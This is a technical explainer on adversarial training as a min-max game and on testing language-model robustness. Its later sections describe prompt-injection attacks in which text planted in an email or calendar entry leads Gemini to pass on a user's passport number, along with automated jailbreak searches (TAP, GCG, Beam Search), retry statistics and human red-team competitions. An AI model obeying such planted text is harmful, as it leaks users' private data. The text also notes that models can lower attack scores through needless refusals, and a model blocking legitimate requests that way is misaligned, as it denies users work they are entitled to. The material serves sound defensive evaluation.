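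The theorem's assumptions can also fail for neural networks in other ways. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, make the loss non-differentiable at some points. PGD may return an attack well below the maximum, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the resulting gradient can then move the defender in the wrong direction. Exact ties between attacks may be rare, but a near tie can cause the same problem, since a step of ordinary size can move the defender past the point where the strongest attack changes. Danskin's theorem makes PGD training plausible but does not guarantee that any particular update helps.

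### A convergence theorem and its price

Wang and colleagues, who introduced FOSC, proved that training on approximate attacks can still converge. They made three assumptions:

1. The gradients with respect to the parameters θ and the input x change at limited rates. The constant L_θx, for example, limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input.
2. Within the allowed set around each training example, the loss is strongly concave in the input. It curves downwards in every direction by at least an amount μ.
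3. The gradient from a random batch has a variance of at most σ² around the full gradient.

Let L_S be the average worst-case loss on the training set and Δ the amount by which it initially exceeds its minimum. If every attack has a FOSC of at most δ, then for a suitable step size and a large enough number of updates T,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{4\sigma\sqrt{\Delta L}}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{2\delta}{\mu}\,L_{\theta x}^2$$

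where L combines the rates from the first assumption with μ. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The second term does not depend on T, so longer training cannot remove the error that an inexact attacker causes. It arises because strong concavity places the attack within √(δ/μ) of the true maximum, and the parameter gradient can change by at most L_θx times that distance. If L_θx is 1, δ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1, the second term is 0.2. With a flatter loss, where μ is 0.01, it is 2.

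The second assumption, that the loss is strongly concave in the input, removes much of the difficulty. A strongly concave loss has a single peak, so an attack with a FOSC of zero has found the worst perturbation, and there are no plateaus or lower peaks where real attacks get stuck. Ordinary image classifiers violate this assumption, because a ReLU network is linear in its input within each of many small regions and the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, so the loss cannot curve downwards within a region. Wang and colleagues justified the assumption by a link to distributionally robust optimisation, a related problem that considers changes to the whole data distribution.

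The conclusion also bounds only an average over all updates, so it guarantees that some checkpoint has a small gradient but not that the last one does. A small gradient does not imply a low loss either. For example, on data with equally many examples of each class, a ReLU network whose weights and biases are all zero has a gradient of zero. It gives every class the same probability whatever the attacker does, so FOSC is also zero, even though the classifier is no better than guessing.

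Jin and colleagues proved a similar result without assuming concavity, requiring instead that every attack come within a fixed amount of the highest possible loss. The bound again has one term that shrinks as 1/√T and another, proportional to the attack's shortfall, that does not. Their condition is more directly relevant than FOSC, but nobody can verify it for a large network without knowing the true maximum.

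*Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a curriculum that raises the number of PGD steps linearly during training while making each step smaller. It reached similar robustness in a third to a half of the usual time. Its convergence theorem also assumes strong concavity. The remaining error in the theorem depends on the distance between an attacked image and the original, so the bound, as stated, does not improve when the attack searches better within the same limits.

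### Why there is no general guarantee

Finding a global Nash equilibrium or a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, and no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. A proof that some algorithm efficiently finds the best defender in every min-max problem would also prove that P = NP, which is an open question. These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be much easier to train.

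Training may also never settle, because gradient descent and ascent can end in a repeating cycle. If it does settle, and the ratio between the attacker's and defender's speeds is fixed, the stable point may not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues proved that as the attacker's speed relative to the defender's grows without limit, the stable points become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. This supports taking many attack steps for each defender update, but it does not guarantee that training reaches a stable point.

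One way to guarantee convergence is to solve an easier problem. Razaviyayn and colleagues describe a method that replaces the full set of perturbations with K attacks found by heuristics. The highest of the K losses equals their highest weighted average, which is linear in the averaging weights, so the inner problem becomes concave. On MNIST, a network trained this way had 94.2% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.4, compared with 78.7% for an earlier adversarial training method. The guarantee covers only the K attacks, not perturbations that all of them miss.

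### When alternating best responses never settle

Solving each player's own problem better can make the overall outcome worse. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies adversarial training of a linear classifier in which the attacker and defender take turns choosing the best response to each other's last move. In the paper, a feature is non-robust if the attacker's limit ε is at least as large as the feature's average size.

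Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and ε is 0.02. If the defender gives it a positive weight, the attacker moves the class +1 average down to −0.01 and the class −1 average up to 0.01. The two averages have now swapped, so the refitted defender gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then reverses direction, which moves the class +1 average to 0.03, and the defender's weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that training never converges if the data contain enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

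The game has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria share the same classifier. In the constructed equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero in both classes. The feature then doesn't help the defender tell the classes apart, so the defender gives it no weight. Against this defender, the full shift of 0.02 would be no better for the attacker than 0.01, but it would give the defender a reason to use the feature again.

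In an experiment with about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time, alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues then wrote the worst-case attack as a function of the classifier's weights and minimised the resulting loss directly, so each update to the classifier accounted for how the attack would change in response. This gave 70% accuracy on both clean and attacked data, which is what the robust feature alone provides.

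They repeated the comparison on handwritten 0s and 1s. Alternating training and direct minimisation gave similar robust accuracy when the defender took one gradient step after each attack. With two steps, alternating training lost about 10 points, and with three it lost almost 20. The failure therefore grew as the defender fitted each outdated attack more closely. Standard PGD training takes one step per attack, so it should suffer less. Methods that train a defender for a long time against a frozen attacker are more prone to it, as in the example of the robot that keeps reversing its lean when the wind changes.

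### Should both players have the same objective?

All of these results assume that the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that this is a mistake for classifiers. Both players' real objective is the classification error, but it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with cross-entropy. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. A defender who reduces it therefore lowers the limit on the error, but an attacker who increases it does not necessarily cause more errors.

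An attacker that maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct over one that makes it wrong. Suppose there are ten classes. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11, or about 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is about 0.71.

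Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the largest margin by which any wrong class beats the correct one:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

In this formula, f_j is the logit for class j, y is the correct label and δ is the perturbation. The maximum is positive exactly when some allowed perturbation causes an error. The BETA attack searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the input with that perturbation.

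On CIFAR-10, training with the new objective removed most of the robust overfitting in a ResNet-18. Under 40-step PGD, robust accuracy was 45.2% at the best checkpoint and 45.0% at the end of training, compared with 45.9% and 39.5% for ordinary PGD training. The best checkpoints were about equally robust, so the new objective mainly made early stopping less important. The PGD-trained network's decline was much smaller when measured with APGD, from 44.4% to 42.6%. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting, but other methods have nearly eliminated it without changing the attacker's objective.

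BETA's robustness estimates came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's on nine leading models. The version of APGD that targets each wrong class did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps, which suggests the objective mattered more than the details of the search.

If the players have different objectives, they share no single loss, so the duality gap does not apply in its usual form. A developer can still measure how much each player could gain under its own objective and report the two gains separately. This also applies to language models when the attacker earns extra reward for well-formed prompts.

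### Practical checks

A developer might monitor the gradient of the worst-case loss. In the game xy, however, the worst-case loss is |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. The gradient is as large at x = 0.001 as at x = 0.5, so it gives no sign that the defender is close to the solution. Jin and colleagues use a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope:

$$\varphi_\lambda(x)=\min_{x'}\Big[\varphi(x')+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|x-x'\|^2\Big]$$

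With λ = 0.1, the envelope's slope is 0.01 at x = 0.001 and reaches 1 only at x = 0.1. For a suitable λ, a small slope means that x is near a point where the worst-case loss is almost stationary. Computing the envelope for a neural network requires solving another min-max problem, so it is more useful in proofs than for monitoring training.

Game-stationarity takes less computation to check. *A Quasi-Newton Subspace Trust Region Algorithm for Nonmonotone Variational Inequalities* (Qiu, Jiang and Chen, 2023) lets each player take one gradient step, moves any value that leaves its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and measures the change, called the residual. At (0.5, 0) in the game xy, a step of size 1 moves the attacker from 0 to 0.5 and leaves the defender in place, so the residual is 0.5. If the attacker is already at its upper limit and its gradient points further up, it adds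 nothing to the residual, which is correct because it has no room to move. Qiu and colleagues applied the check to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator. Like other first-order checks, it has the weakness that a flat region also gives a small residual.

Estimating the duality gap requires two searches, one for a better attacker against the current defender and one for a better defender against the current attacker. Each search may miss the best response, so the estimate is never above the true gap. A large estimate proves that the players are not at an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that both searches were weak. The second search also answers a question of limited practical interest, because real attackers do not stay fixed. For the defender alone, the relevant quantity is its exploitability, which is how much a best-responding attacker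 could gain over the current one:

$$\max_{y'} f(x,y')-f(x,y)$$

Saving the attacker and defender at intervals, then testing every saved attacker against every saved defender, can reveal cycling that the current players' scores do not show. The table below gives the losses from these tests for the spiral in the game xy.

| | Defender at step 0 (x = 0.50) | Defender at step 30 (x = −0.57) | Defender at step 60 (x = 0.64) |
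|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at step 15 (y = 0.54) | 0.27 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| Attacker at step 45 (y = −0.61) | −0.30 | 0.35 | −0.39 |

By step 30, the defender had learned to beat the attacker from step 15, but by step 60 it was losing to that attacker again, and by more than at the start. This loss of an earlier skill is called adversarial forgetting. If training had made lasting progress, later defenders would have done at least as well as earlier ones against every earlier attacker. Wallace and colleagues used a similar comparison to check that GPT-Red was not merely cycling.

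The table also suggests that a defender would do better by choosing at random between the checkpoints from steps 30 and 60. The average x is then about 0.03, so an attacker who cannot see the choice can raise the expected loss to only about 0.03, compared with about 0.6 against either checkpoint alone.

A checkpoint table contains only the attackers that training produced. The defender from the nine rounds of Go training, for example, still lost to attackers trained outside its series. The table can also include attackers from other training runs, as in the swaps between robot populations, but those attackers learned to beat other defenders and may not exploit this one's weaknesses.

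Training a fresh attacker against the frozen defender addresses this directly, because it searches for the best response to that defender. In the game xy at (0.5, 0), the true exploitability is 0.5. A fresh attacker that reaches y = 0.2 raises the loss by 0.1, which proves that the exploitability is at least 0.1. An attacker that gets stuck at y = 0 gains nothing, even though the exploitability is still 0.5.

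A fresh attacker's result is a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker succeeds, training has not converged to a robust solution, but if it fails, either the defender is robust or the attacker was trained badly. Failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the same training procedure, with the same amount of computation, has produced attackers that beat comparable defenders. Even then, a better attacker might succeed. An upper bound on exploitability requires either a mathematical guarantee or an exact calculation, which is practical only for very small networks.

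### Convergence on the training data

Even a proof that training had found the global minimax point would apply only to the objective that the developer optimised. That objective averages over a finite set of examples, as does the loss L_S in Wang and colleagues' theorem. Qiu and colleagues proved that, under regularity conditions, the minimax and stationary points of a problem based on N random samples approach those of the underlying problem as N grows without limit. Their result does not establish how close these points are when N is 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

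In adversarial training, the gap between training and test performance under attack can be large, and in robust overfitting it grows as training continues. Schmidt and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet that had nearly converged on its training objective but misclassified about half of the attacked test images.

When the training set is small, adversarial training can give lower robust accuracy on new inputs than ordinary training, though it improves it with enough data. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) showed this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for a natural class of perturbations that people can see.

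## What tests show that robustness will last against new attackers?

A defender will face attackers that did not exist when its training ended, and no test can include them. Developers can only imitate them by testing the defender against attacks that were kept out of training and attacks that adapt to the finished defender.

### What to keep out of training

The mildest test uses familiar attacks on inputs the defender has not seen, such as new conversations or images. A developer can also hold out whole attack strategies or task domains from training, for example by testing a defender trained on email on coding tasks. Holding out an attack algorithm tests the defender against a different way of searching for attacks. Human attackers may try things that none of the developer's algorithms would.

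Changing one of these at a time makes the cause of a drop in robustness clear. A final test should change them all together, as a real attacker might. A new algorithm does not guarantee a new strategy, because two algorithms can produce the same one. This may have happened in the tests of MAGIC.

Splitting attacks at random can also put the same strategy in both the training and test data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed successful attacks from a public competition and found 63 near copies of one template, which worked in 21 scenarios. A random split would put some copies in each set, and the defender could pass the test by recognising the template. Developers should therefore group attacks by strategy before splitting them.

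### When a test becomes training data

Held-out attacks no longer give an unbiased estimate of a model's robustness once developers use the results to choose that model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a defender, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on its own random sample of 100 attacks. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will, by chance, be about 5% on average. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the reported attack success rate will be about half the true rate, even though no test attack was in the training data. Testing that version on a fresh sample would give about 10%.

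The problem gets worse when developers study the failures and write new training examples to fix them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) describes a toy model in which developers correct every failure that their usual evaluation detects. The score on that evaluation stays at 100% while undetected failures accumulate, and only a separate audit can find them.

One remedy is to use one set of attacks to guide decisions during development and a separate set, used only once, for the final report. The second set also needs replacing over time. Dziemian and colleagues published the software for their competition but withheld most of the attack texts, and they plan new scenarios for each round. They also gave AI companies the attacks that succeeded against the companies' own models. A company that trains on those attacks will need different ones for its next test.

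### Old and new attacks on Gemini 2.5

Old attacks are easy to rerun, but the results can be misleading. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind trained partly on automatically generated prompt injections. The researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts involved five tools that the adversarial training had left out.

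They then ran three attack algorithms against Gemini 2.5 itself. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar event that the user asks Gemini to summarise, and succeeds if Gemini calls a function that passes on the user's passport number. Each algorithm optimises its text on invented conversations, and its score is the share of new conversations in which its best text works. In TAP, a language model writes and refines the text. Actor-Critic adds a second model that suggests improvements, and Beam Search appends random tokens that make the harmful function call more likely.

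| Attack, optimised against the model it is tested on | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5's adversarial training covered the email function but not the calendar. All six attack success rates fell, by an average of 47 percentage points, but TAP still succeeded in 94.6% of calendar conversations. Shi and colleagues concluded that testing with replayed attacks alone would have made the model look more robust than it was.

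Adaptation does not explain the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%. The lower figure is an average over many stored texts, several tools and three kinds of private data, while the higher one is for the best text in a single scenario. A cleaner comparison would replay old texts and optimise new ones in the same scenario, then report the best of each. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which may have made it easier to attack with ordinary language, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Because training and testing used the same attack algorithms, the results provide little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar ones.

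Beam Search's 0% result calls for similar caution. When Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, re-optimised attacks matched or beat replayed ones in 16 of 24 cases but did worse in the other eight. An adaptive attacker can also reuse an old attack text, so in those eight cases the search had missed a more effective attack. Shi and colleagues suspected that an effect like gradient masking was the cause. A developer should run both kinds of test and report the more damaging result.

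Other comparisons also show that stored attacks can understate how often adaptive attackers succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for the model Qwen3-4B. On average, the strongest stored attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Stored attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, on the model GPT-OSS-20B. BCT did better against stored attacks, but attackers trained separately against each finished defender succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defences that originally had very low reported attack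 success rates.

### Robustness as a cost to the attacker

A defence that a determined attacker can always break is still useful if breaking it takes enough effort. In the calendar scenario, TAP used 4,320 queries to find its best text against Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 against Gemini 2.5, so there is no sign that adversarial training made this attack require more queries.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, systematically measured how much compute attacks need. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, because it is clear whether an attack on a classifier has succeeded. The Pythia models had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models had from 0.5 to 14 billion, but the team adversarially trained only those with up to 7 billion.

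In each round of training, GCG, the gradient-based search for added text, attacked 200 examples. The model then trained on 1,000 clean and attacked examples, including attacks from earlier rounds. The number of GCG steps rose from 8 to 64 over the run, because attacks of a fixed strength almost stopped succeeding in later rounds. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Howe and colleagues then changed the attack in several ways:

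- With 128 GCG steps, twice the maximum in training, models of every size kept much of their robustness.
- Training on GCG also protected every size against BEAST, a weaker search that uses no gradients.
- Training on random tokens gave only limited protection against GCG. Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models improved less.
- When the attacker inserted its text 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, but some small ones stopped improving.
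- When the text came at the beginning, robustness did not transfer reliably at any size.

They also calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% chance of success on one input. If D is the compute spent on adversarial training and A the compute needed for the attack, a straight line on logarithmic axes means

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

where s is the slope. At s = 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the attacker's cost. At s = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the defender must spend four times as much to double it. The slope was below 1 for every model size in the main spam experiment, so attackers could keep up without increasing their spending as fast as the defender. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack or threat model was new.

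A slope below 1 does not show whether the attack or the defence takes more compute in total, because the developer trains the model once, whereas the attacker in this calculation spends compute again on each input. Larger models also shifted the curves in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers of limited size.

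Canale reanalysed the same data in 2026 to find out how much training compute a defender needs to bring GCG's success rate below 10%. On the spam task, for models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for defence, while its original training had used ten times as much. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which may have made the trend look more favourable. No model trained on random tokens met the target against GCG, so more training on a weak attack would not necessarily have helped.

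The computation needed for a successful attack also depends on the method. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plotted success against the attacker's total computation for three attacks on chat models. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Much of this increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large, since each GCG step queries it many times. The increase was only 2.8-fold for JailBroken, which fills in ready-made templates, so an attacker with a choice would use the templates.

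A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training cost 43% more to attack with PAIR than the original model, and 16% more with templates. But it was easier to attack with GCG, which reached 50% success within ten steps and never did so against the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the safety training had used natural-language attacks, which look very different from GCG's token sequences. They did not design attacks for each defence, so the true costs could be lower.

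### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 64%, because 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. A 2% success rate therefore offers little protection if the attacker can retry freely.

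Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to comply. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. Their language-model judge counted none of the requests as successful with one response per request, and 50% with 100 responses per request. With 100 responses, a simpler judge that only checked that refusal phrases were absent counted 100%, although some responses were incoherent or unrelated.

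More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 1% of safe responses for harmful ones, independently each time, it will report at least one false success in 100 safe responses about 63% of the time. When a test keeps only the worst of many responses, people should check a sample of the reported attack successes.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and share a single success rate p, which is not true of real attempts. When p is an average over tasks that differ in vulnerability, the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. For example, if every attempt succeeds on 2% of tasks and none succeeds on the other 98%, the average success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 50. An attacker who learns from failed attempts, however, can do better than the formula predicts.

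Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled the differences between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a share S_n of requests has failed after n attempts, they predict the share after N attempts as

$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

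A small α means that many requests have a very low chance of success per attempt, so further attempts raise the success rate slowly. If 60% of requests have failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is about 84%. In tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks could also change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

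Forecasts far beyond the data are uncertain. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this power law and proposes a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely resistant requests. If that is right, the power law could underestimate how often attacks succeed after very many attempts.

A small test with no successes also leaves much uncertainty. After zero successes in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

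$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports an adaptive attack with no successes in 30. If those were independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 9.5%, and an attacker with 50 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. Zero successes in 300 attempts would lower the limit to 1%, but an attacker with 50 attempts at that rate would still have a 39% chance of succeeding. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes. These limits apply only to the attack that the developer ran, on similar tasks.

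### Useful work and needless refusals

A model can lower attack success by refusing more often, so every robustness score should come with results on ordinary tasks and on harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Shi and colleagues tested a warning to Gemini not to reveal private information. Adding it to Gemini 2.5 lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. But a user may want Gemini to share a passport number, for example to book a flight, and the warning could block that too. Only a test that includes such legitimate requests would show how often the warning blocks them.

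Differences in refusals can also distort comparisons between models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that TAP succeeded 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Adjusted for this difference, the success rates were 12.1% and 9.7%, so Fable 5's more frequent refusals explained part of its advantage. The study's overall attack success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Developers therefore need to test each release rather than rely on results from the previous one.

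### What human attackers add

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection against AI agents. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

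Claude Opus 4.5 had a low attack success rate, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of working attacks. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so some of this growth could come from reworded copies of the same attacks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is a useful check on Google DeepMind's own published tests, which used the Flash version and text-based function calls. Gemini 2.5's development included adversarial training, yet participants broke the Pro version in all 37 scenarios. It was weakest when it operated a computer through screenshots, where 16.2% of attack attempts succeeded.

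People also share and reuse discoveries, so their attempts are far from independent. For some models, successes came faster after participants found a template that worked in many scenarios. A success rate measured before such a discovery would have underestimated the later rate.

When the organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Old attacks on weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong one. Many attacks failed when rerun on the model they had beaten, so a single replay doesn't reliably show whether an attack works.

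The competition's success rates are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. But they could plant only one text and could not continue the attack over several turns. A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results. Developers need both human and automated tests, because human tests are not always harder. GPT-Red, for example, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios than human competitors had.

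### Matching tests to claims

Each claim below assumes a good result, enough attempts and normal performance on harmless tasks.

| Test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Familiar attacks on new inputs | The defender did not just memorise its training inputs |
| Held-out strategies | Robustness extends to some unfamiliar tricks |
| Held-out task domains | Robustness carries over to those kinds of work |
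| Held-out attack algorithms | Robustness does not depend on one search method |
| Replayed attacks | Those particular attacks now rarely work |
| Attacks re-optimised or retrained against the finished defender | The tested methods find few weaknesses within their budget, which limits exploitability only for those methods |
| Success plotted against attacker compute | The tested attacks need a stated amount of compute |
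| Repeated attempts on each task | The defender usually withstands that many retries |
| Human competition | People with the stated access, time and incentives rarely succeed |
| Ordinary tasks and harmless requests that resemble attacks | Robustness does not come from refusing or abandoning useful work |
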